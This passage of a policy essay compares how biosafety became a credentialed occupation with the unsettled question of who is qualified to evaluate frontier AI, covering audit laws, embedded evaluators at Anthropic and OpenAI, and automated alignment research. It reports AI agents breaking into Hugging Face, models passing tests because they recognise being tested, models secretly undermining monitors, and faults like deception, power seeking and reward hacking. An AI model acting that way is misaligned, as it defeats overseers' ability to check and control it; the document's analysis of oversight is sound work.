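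Wilensky expected an occupation to form an association first and then campaign for legal protection, but NIH required universities to have biosafety officers before the officers had an association. An occupation may therefore not need to campaign for itself if a large funder wants its work done.

A study presented at the 1987 conference suggests why a committee's approval is not enough. The researcher taught 14 laboratory employees the safety rules and then watched them for six months without telling them. They followed the rules for six to eight weeks, but then some began eating in restricted areas, washing their hands badly or working without gloves. The group was very small, but the result supports having someone who keeps visiting the laboratory.

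### Registration and certification

ABSA created two voluntary credentials in the 1990s. One of them, registration, is based on an applicant's record and normally requires a degree and five years of experience, according to ABSA International's *Credentialing Evaluation FAQ* (2023). An applicant without a degree can substitute another eight years of biosafety work, for a total of 13.

Certification requires an examination, which ABSA first developed with the American Society for Microbiology. ABSA International's *Certified Biological Safety Professional (CBSP)* describes candidates as experienced people who have managed or overseen a biosafety programme. They must also have passed at least one course in microbiology or molecular biology.

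Other bodies have similar schemes. In Britain, ISTR's *Biosafety Accreditation Scheme* registers people as practitioners after an accredited course and two years of relevant experience. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA) certifies people in particular skills for five years at a time. Some of these specialisms are tiny, with IFBA (2026) listing 55 certificates worldwide for choosing, installing and using safety cabinets.

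None of these credentials is a licence. NIH requires some universities to have a biosafety officer but does not require the officer to be registered or certified, so a university can still appoint a scientist with neither credential, as universities did in the 1970s. Biosafety therefore passes the test of legally required roles, if conditions on public money count as legal requirements, but it has only weak control over who may practise.

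### Whom the Guidelines left out

A company that took no NIH money could ignore the Guidelines, but DuPont and the drug company Schering had adopted them voluntarily by 1984. Large companies had reason to do so, since an accident could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws, though a small company with less to lose might not have adopted them.

Some governments imposed mandatory rules on recombinant DNA work instead of relying on voluntary adoption. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that covered all such work within its limits, including work by companies. From 1978, Britain required anyone planning such work to notify the authorities. The US Congress considered several bills in the same years but passed none.

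The Guidelines also applied only to recombinant and, later, synthetic genetic material. A researcher growing an ordinary disease-causing bacterium could fall outside them, even if it was much more dangerous than a modified one. And the Guidelines don't require a biosafety officer at institutions that do only lower-risk work. Middle Tennessee State University (2025) says in its draft safety manual that it doesn't have one.

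Even where the Guidelines apply, the committees vary in quality. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of institutions for their committees' minutes. It reported that some committees rarely or never met and that others approved projects with almost no discussion. The group was looking for failures, so its examples may not have been typical. But laboratories can also have faults despite approval on paper. In 1977 the University of North Carolina checked 28 safety cabinets and found that only three had been tested since their installation five years earlier. Nearly two-thirds had leaks in one set of filters.

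The main argument for local committees, and a good one, is that their members know the building and the people, unlike a reviewer in Washington. But those members also judge the work of colleagues they see every day. NIH has a similar conflict of interest because it both funds the research and oversees its safety. A more serious version of that conflict discredited the Atomic Energy Commission.

### The anthrax letters and the select agent rules

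In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a trusted employee carried out the attack, and good containment did not prevent it.

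Until 2002, an American laboratory had to register to ship or receive the most dangerous organisms, known as select agents, but it could keep those it already had without telling the government. That year Congress required every laboratory that held them to register, whoever paid for its research. The FBI checks everyone who will have access to select agents, and people with serious criminal convictions, among others, cannot work with them. Each laboratory must also name a responsible official who answers to the government for its compliance, and many gave this job to their biosafety officer.

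The FBI's approval resembles a licence, because nobody may handle the organisms without it. But the FBI looks for reasons to distrust a person and doesn't test competence. Its check would probably not have stopped Ivins, who had no criminal record. Since 2012 employers have therefore also had to assess whether people are suitable to work with the most dangerous agents, and to keep monitoring them for signs of trouble.

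A case at Texas A&M University shows how much stronger these rules are than a committee. In 2006 a researcher there caught brucellosis, a disease caused by a select agent, and the university did not report it. The Sunshine Project uncovered the infection the next year by requesting the university's records. The government suspended all the university's work with select agents and later fined it $1 million.

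### The Fink report and the bird flu experiments

Locks and background checks can secure a dangerous organism but not the knowledge of how to make one. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus enabled it to kill vaccinated mice. Someone who read the report might try the same change on smallpox.

A committee of the US National Academies, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, considered what to do about such research. Its 2004 report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special review, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a disease spread. The Fink report recommended that existing biosafety committees review these experiments before they began, and that a national board advise on difficult cases. Its proposals relied mainly on scientists and journals to police themselves. The government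 created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that year, but the board could only give advice.

The board's hardest case came in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had paid for both projects, and the board saw the papers only after the experiments were finished. It first asked the journals to leave out the details. In March 2012 it reversed its position and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and both appeared in full.

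Supporters of this work said it would show which mutations to look for in wild viruses and help in preparing vaccines. Opponents thought that an accident could start the very pandemic the researchers hoped to prevent. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, two leading opponents, estimated the danger by multiplying two probabilities. Records from high-containment laboratories suggested a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would be infected. Models of flu suggested a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. At the lower end this gives:

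0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

That is one pandemic in 10,000 years of work by a single laboratory, or one in about 830 years at the upper end. Fouchier replied that infection rates from other laboratories did not apply to his, where workers had extra protection and had been vaccinated. He calculated that such an accident should happen less than once in a billion years.

The two sides mainly disagreed about which past accidents were relevant and whether several safeguards could fail together. Engineers also had to consider whether a reactor's pumps and cables could fail together, but they could test the parts and learn from operating reactors. Nobody can estimate the risk from laboratory-made flu by counting the pandemics it has caused, and even one would be too many.

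Policy has since alternated between restricting and allowing this work. The government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, allowed them again under a new review system in 2017, and published a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended funding for potentially dangerous work and called for a replacement for the 2024 policy.

### Why biosecurity remained a policy network

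Biosafety officers have daily work in every institution that handles dangerous organisms. They inspect safety cabinets, train new students and investigate when a worker falls ill. The hardest questions in biosecurity come up less often and mostly in governments: which experiments to fund, what to publish and which countries might be making weapons. A university needs answers to these questions only occasionally, so it has little reason to employ its own specialist.

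It is also hard to set an exam in biosecurity. A biosafety examiner can ask how to clean up a spill, because people have dropped the dishes and measured the result, but there is no comparable answer to whether a government should have published Fouchier's paper. Advising well on that might require knowing about virology, terrorist groups and how scientists behave, and few people know about all three. Biosecurity is closer to what Haas called an epistemic community, a network of expert advisers, though its members agree less about evidence than his account requires.

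Other occupations took on the routine work that the law created. The FBI does the background checks, and biosafety officers often look after the inventories and locks. ABSA International now holds a joint biosafety and biosecurity conference but lists credentials only for biosafety professionals.

People therefore enter biosecurity policy much as they enter AI policy, through degrees in other subjects, personal contacts and fellowships. The Center for Health Security, now part of Johns Hopkins University, has run a fellowship for people early in their biosecurity careers since 2012. Fellows usually keep their existing jobs and meet officials and senior experts. This is a cheap way to build a network, and it suits a field that needs people inside many organisations. The fellowship doesn't create jobs for them, though some can now find work testing models at AI companies.

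### What happens to the money after a scare

US spending on civilian defence against biological attack rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to several billion within two years. Attention then faded, and federal grants to prepare hospitals for emergencies roughly halved between 2004 and 2014. Ebola brought more than $5 billion in emergency money at the end of 2014. The White House later set up a pandemic team but disbanded it as a separate unit in 2018, less than two years before Covid-19. A career that depends on such money is risky because funding may be cut halfway through the ten years it can take to train a specialist.

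Emergency spending leaves behind useful things, as its defenders point out, such as vaccine stockpiles, laboratories and people who stay in the field, but some of these also add to the danger. So many institutions built high-containment laboratories after 2001 that by 2009, according to congressional auditors, no federal agency knew how many there were. Each new laboratory gave more people access to dangerous organisms. It also needed someone to keep it safe, so the boom probably created more lasting work for biosafety officers than for biosecurity analysts.

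Private donors have not ended the funding cycle. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported biosecurity in the 2000s and then left the field. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have more than doubled since 2025. This helps while it lasts, but it leaves policy work dependent on one foundation's priorities.

### The rules and the workforce in late 2026

In July, the U.S. government published *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaces the earlier policies and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The policy defines this as experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Five of the seven ways closely match items on the Fink report's list. Designing an organism on a computer remains mostly permitted, but a government group will monitor how AI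 affects biology.

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether a project falls, or might fall, under the ban. A project that might fall under it goes first to a committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five members who know the life sciences. If an agency wants to fund the project, a new national board reviews it and makes a recommendation. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

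*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that whether the rules apply now depends on the possible consequences of the research, rather than on a short list of organisms. This covers dangers nobody has thought to list, but it requires much more judgement. The policy sets no qualification for the people who will exercise that judgement, and their institutions do not have to include a biosafety officer on the review committee.

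Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomed both the ban and the flexible definition in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026). Other specialists fear that the policy will stop carefully regulated work and leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy's effects will depend largely on how the new board interprets "significant negative societal consequences". The funding agencies were given until 18 October to set up the board and until mid-November to issue guidance.

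In August NIH also proposed replacing the fifty-year-old Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to natural disease-causing organisms and toxins, closing one of the oldest gaps. Committees would have to publish their minutes and accident reports, so outsiders could see which ones do their job. Institutions could report near misses confidentially to a separate national centre. The comment period closes on 19 October, and the new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

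The draft would still require an officer only for work at the two highest containment levels or with organisms engineered to spread a gene through a wild population. It would no longer require one for work with large cultures, so a few institutions might not need an officer anymore. It also doesn't specify what credential an officer should have.

It is unclear how many jobs this will create. One passage of the July policy requires a review committee and a designated contact only at institutions with potentially dangerous projects, while another requires them at every institution with any federal life-science funding. A university could also give the new duties to its existing biosafety officer instead of hiring someone. Nobody publishes a reliable count of biosafety officers or of people working in biosecurity.

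Both sets of rules still largely do not apply to companies that take no federal money, though the select agent law does. The July policy encourages these companies to adopt similar oversight and acknowledges that only new legislation could stop privately funded gain-of-function research.

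## Who decides who is qualified to judge an AI system safe?

A university hiring a biosafety officer can ask whether a candidate has passed an examination, but a government choosing someone to judge whether an advanced AI system is safe has no equivalent examination to rely on. People in several occupations think the job is theirs.

### Five claims to the same work

Each occupation would investigate the attack on Hugging Face differently. An alignment researcher would ask what in the agents' training led them to break in. A safety engineer, used to aircraft or chemical plants, would ask which barriers should have stopped them and whether one fault disabled several at once. A security specialist would treat the agents as intruders and trace their route. An AI ethics scholar would ask who was harmed and why nobody had consulted them about the risk. An auditor would compare OpenAI's description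 of its controls with the records of how they worked.

A thorough investigation needs all five, but Abbott's theory predicts that each occupation will try to describe the whole problem in its own terms. Money and jobs go to the occupation whose description officials accept. For example, a regulator who sees a dangerous model mainly as a security weakness will hire people who can break into networks, while one who sees it as a system with the wrong goals will hire people who have published on alignment.

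Safety engineers can cite a large review of AI safety research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two indexes of academic papers for work that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They cut the resulting 2,783 papers to 383 by discarding those that had no clear safety motive or dealt with one narrow application.

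They then sorted the 383 papers into eight kinds of danger. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted images that make a classifier fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy, and very few dealt explicitly with human extinction. She concludes that AI safety is the newest branch of an old engineering tradition and that lawmakers should treat it as one.

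The review is good evidence that many researchers were working on AI safety without writing about extinction, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the growth that followed ChatGPT, and it left out most preprints and all forum posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits. Their search terms probably affected the results too. "Robust" is a common statistical word for methods that tolerate bad data, so searching for it was bound to turn up many papers on noise and outliers.

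Counting papers also can't show who is competent to judge a frontier model. A method that helps a classifier cope with blurred photographs may be useless against an agent that hides what it is doing. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, as when early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict airworthiness rules. But an AI model, unlike an aircraft, might behave better because it is being inspected. Navaie considers this the main difference between AI and the older engineering fields, since a model may pass a test only because it recognised that it was being tested.

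Researchers do not agree on which papers are about safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares two teams' attempts to classify the same 4,317 papers with the help of language models. The second team agreed with 81% of the first team's ethics labels but only 27% of its safety labels. It put another 31% of the first team's safety papers under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The teams had used different definitions, and counting the reliability papers as safety would raise the agreement to 58%. A ministry that wanted a list of safety experts would therefore get very different names depending on whose definition it used.

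Ethics is easier to identify partly because it has its own conferences, where the two classifications agreed on more than 95% of papers. At NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, they agreed on 37%.

Safety and ethics researchers seem to agree more on what the dangers of AI are than on how to study them. In August 2026, *Studying People to Study AI* reported on a survey of 93 of these researchers and interviews with 17. The respondents broadly agreed on how serious four example dangers were, including human extinction and biased decisions. Researchers who study AI together with its users and institutions strongly favoured experiments and interviews with people over automated tests. Technical researchers favoured them much less, and also worked least with other disciplines. One technical researcher thought interviews and similar evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers.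 A researcher on the other side complained that an "obsession with scaling" led people to dismiss small, careful studies.

The survey probably understates the hostility between the camps. It recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring them together, so people who refuse to deal with the other side were less likely to take part, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Even these fairly friendly researchers would have trouble writing an examination together. They could probably agree on which dangers a candidate should know about, but would argue over whether the candidate needs to know how to run a study of human users.

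### What stands in for a credential

People who choose evaluators therefore rely on papers, fellowships, references and the names of former employers. The survey's organisers similarly looked for at least one published paper or a senior post in a relevant organisation when they chose whom to invite from the conference.

The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI gives some of these signs a formal role. It lists several ways to recognise a competent evaluator, including a doctorate or respected publications, having designed a widely used evaluation method, and three years of practical work in a relevant area.

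Papers are evidence that someone can finish research and convince reviewers, but hardly anyone checks alignment papers independently afterwards. A fellowship is evidence that a mentor once chose the person, and MATS has found it hard to predict from an application who will do well. References are useful when the referee knows the candidate's work, though in such a small field the referee often knows the employer too.

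Employers' names are the most awkward substitute, because the most impressive employers are the companies that need checking. One policy manager told the interviewers that people assume the AI companies have the best scientists and therefore know what they are talking about, which the manager called "very problematic". Another interviewee said that some people in AI safety think little good research has come from universities. The same career can therefore count for or against someone, depending on who reads their CV.

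Professional bodies for auditors and privacy specialists now offer certificates in the related fields of AI auditing and AI governance. These mainly cover risk management, regulation and record-keeping, so a holder may never have tested a model for dangerous abilities.

All the informal substitutes share the weakness that nobody can take them away. An evaluator who carelessly approves a dangerous model may lose some reputation but keeps the doctorate, the papers and the years at a famous company.

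### Attempts at a common standard

In July 2026, Navaie proposed assessing research claims against a code instead of certifying people. The code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. A reviewer rates a paper on each principle using three levels. The code also has four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can show dangerous or commercially secret results to a few trusted checkers without publishing them.

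In a trial on eight alignment papers, the markers' agreement scored 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That suggests people can apply the code consistently, though eight papers is very few. It doesn't show that papers with high marks are more often right. The papers scored close to zero on the principle about recording uncertainty, even though most alignment papers discuss their limitations in ordinary prose.

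A journal or foundation could adopt the code without waiting for a law, but whoever adopts it first is at a disadvantage. A researcher who waits six months for an outside team to repeat an experiment may see a rival publish first. Navaie recognises this and wants conferences, funders and companies to adopt the code together. The code is meant to let outsiders inspect and challenge the evidence, and he does not claim that following it makes a model safe.

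The closest thing to a general association is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit founded in 2024 and based in Paris. Stuart Russell is its president. It holds conferences, publishes policy positions and supports research and education. Its meetings bring safety and ethics researchers together, although one interviewee felt that safety still dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence". A body that certifies competence has to turn some people away, but the association is trying to attract as many as possible. It does not examine or discipline practitioners.

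Britain has gone further towards planning a profession. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and telling others whether they can trust them. It proposed to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills required, and to move towards certifying or registering individuals later. The government had already counted more than 500 firms offering AI assurance in Britain. Very few of them test frontier models, so a British standard may suit people who check recruitment software much better than it suits people who look for signs that a model is deceiving its makers.

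### What the laws require

A law that requires companies to have their systems checked creates paid work, but its details determine who gets that work. European Union law already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it allows a developer's own staff to do the evaluation.

The EU code of practice goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they obey the law, and signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators. The two main exceptions are when a company's new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the company has searched early enough and found no suitable evaluators. The shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a company from outside evaluation. Companies choose and pay their evaluators under the code, but the European Commission can also appoint its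 own independent experts to examine a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require an outside audit. Large developers must publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. They will also pay for a new office to oversee them, within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The Act therefore creates jobs for state officials but not for private auditors.

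Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 dealt more directly with who may check. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, after considering the qualifications of each body's staff and its independence from the industry. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage. This would have given companies a good reason to pay for certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

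The other bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors. Anyone carrying out an audit required by state law would have to enrol and pay a fee. The bill would also limit auditors' other ties to the companies they audit. Enrolment would not test auditors' competence, but members of the public could report misconduct.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly independent audits from 2028. It comes closer than the other measures to meeting the fifth test of a profession, legally required roles, because auditors would have regular work that no donor or chief executive could cancel. It would also meet the sixth test only if the state controlled who counts as an auditor.

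Audit laws may create fewer jobs than their supporters expect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project that will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work. If five developers each needed an audit of that size once a year, the work would require ten full-time staff. Evaluations every four months, as in the Massachusetts bill, would raise that to 30. Apollo is looking at only one kind of danger, so full audits could need several times as many people. Even five times as many, or 150 posts, would be few compared with the number of fellows now in training.

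### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The argument for embedding evaluators is that an outsider who sees only a finished model arrives too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack caused trouble long before release, so testing the final version could not have prevented it. Much of the danger also depends on how a company uses and monitors its models internally, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Apollo sells this kind of work and hoped to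 become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case strongly supports its argument.

Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that the comparison fails because a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Gyges also doubted that METR was independent enough. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Accountants normally have to withdraw from an audit if they have lived with or dated the people being audited.

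These are strong objections to treating METR as a regulator but weaker ones to giving it access, because an evaluator that the company can expel may still learn and publish a good deal first. Expelling it would also embarrass the company, at least while the public is paying attention.

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outsider, and make a board committee responsible for getting any problems fixed.

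The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The signatories will meet to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that some measures will become law.

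*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's call for an external "auditor or evaluator". This wording leaves open the dispute between occupations over who is qualified. An accounting firm could check whether staff followed the company's procedures, while an organisation like METR would also test the model. The outsider would assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could get a favourable report if they worked as planned.

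### The evaluators Anthropic chose

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

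The choice also fits poorly with Anthropic's own conditions. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. They also need to understand how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Accenture has a growing joint business with Anthropic, so it has more to lose from a damning report than a firm with no ties would, although it is large enough that it could reasonably say it doesn't depend on Anthropic.

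The same announcement included METR, six of whose employees now have Anthropic equipment, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, it gets more information and can publish without approval. METR is at the third, which gives it employee-like access and similar freedom to publish.

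Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms seem to have improved during negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

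SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest level of access. It is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report, and Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access afterwards. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, thinks access isn't enough and that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. A repeatable test lets a second team check the first team's results, which is especially useful when neither team has been certified.

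Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks the main problem is money. He told CNBC that evaluators need a workable business model (article reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). METR depends on donations, which limits its size. The six people it placed at Anthropic equal about a sixth of the staff METR had earlier in the year, so it probably couldn't place a team that large at every frontier developer without hiring many more people.

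### OpenAI's more limited access

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, about six weeks after it dismissed the three safety researchers. Each organisation has a defined task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

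Apollo will investigate whether models secretly undermine the controls on them. It wants to know whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unflattering.

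A stricter condition prevents Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence least likely to appear in documents.

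Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like ordinary contract work. He welcomes all four choices but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get access for particular assessments, not the general access an employee has. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman had pledged. It also called the programme a first phase, so wider access may follow.

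California is also trying to establish what went wrong at OpenAI, through a lawsuit that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against the company in the same week. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that involved a loss of control. A court can force a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. But a lawsuit deals with harm that has already happened, and the judge will probably have to rely on experts whose competence is as hard to establish as any evaluator's.

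### METR's report on Anthropic

METR had examined Anthropic several times before its staff moved in. METR's *Featured Research* lists four such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. The last dealt with Anthropic's claims about the danger from AI systems that do AI research, and METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, so the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

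This is some evidence that social ties don't prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. A harder test came on 5 November, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff saw internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

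The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. But it was also partly welcome, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and investors may like to hear that its products make research faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The arrangement would have faced a harder test if the report had contradicted the company's account of itself.

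METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't properly check them because Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions were missing. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR wrote that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

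McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that an exact account of what caused the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would also help competitors go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything important about how it trains its models. A state official with the right clearance could have inspected the missing evidence and reported whether it supported the conclusion.

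This much secrecy was new. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had said that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Closer access therefore seems to have given METR more evidence, of which the public saw a smaller share.

The report also raised the question of who decides when a danger has become serious. Anthropic's safety policy sets risk thresholds at which the company must take further precautions, including one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that this threshold seemed to her to have been crossed already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own view in the coming weeks. METR's staff can give their opinions, but Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed. McCandlish stressed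 that this investigation began before the September pledge and was separate from it, so the report is only a partial guide to how the embedded teams will work.

### The case for early certification

Supporters of certification want someone to be accountable before a disaster happens. Developers now pick their own evaluators, and the public has no easy way to tell a careful evaluator from a careless one. A certificate that an independent board could withdraw would give evaluators something to lose. It could also help them resist pressure from clients. An evaluator asked to tone down a report could answer that doing so would end their career, and the developer would get the same answer from every other certified evaluator.

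The main objection is that nobody knows yet what an examination should test. Until recently, evaluators commonly tested a finished model shortly before its release. A board that had started certifying people in 2024 would probably have examined them on that practice. Within two years, the agent incidents would have made much of the syllabus look inadequate, and people who had studied hard for the certificate would have had a reason to defend the old methods.

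Early certification could favour the organisations already doing the work. METR, Apollo and the big accounting and consulting firms would probably supply many of the people who wrote the first standards. Suppose those standards required three years' experience of testing frontier models. Only the developers, the state institutes and the few evaluators with access could provide that experience, so the developers would indirectly control who qualified. An ethics scholar or a safety engineer from the aircraft industry might never qualify, even though each might notice a danger that the existing evaluators missed.

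A strict standard could also lead to less outside checking. An examination that excluded half of today's evaluators would make a shortage worse, and under the European code a company that can't find a suitable evaluator may go without one.

These objections apply mainly to tests of technical competence, and much less to rules about conduct. Whatever method evaluators use, rules can forbid them to own shares in the company they assess, make them wait before taking a job there, and require them to disclose who paid and what the company removed from the report. METR and Anthropic already agree on parts of this. Britain also plans to address conduct first, by writing a code of ethics before a certification scheme.

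Rules of conduct can't stop an honest but incompetent evaluator from declaring a dangerous model safe. Certification could begin where methods are more settled, such as in security testing, where employers have long used practical exams that require candidates to break into a practice network. For other parts of the job, a regulator could pay two teams to examine the same model separately, then publish their disagreements. Over time, this would show which methods and evaluators were reliable. The regulator could choose both teams and bill the developer, so that the developer couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with another contract.

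## Will AI systems do the safety work themselves?

Paying two teams to examine the same model helps only if the people on them can still do the job. AI systems already do some alignment research, and they may be able to do much of the rest by the time a student who starts training now has finished.

### Ten faults that agents can work on

One of the best tests of automated safety research came out of Anthropic's own fellowship. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI agents that look for ways to train a fault out of a model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, and worked mainly on small, freely available models. They dealt with ten faults:

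| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in material it is reading |
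| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours.

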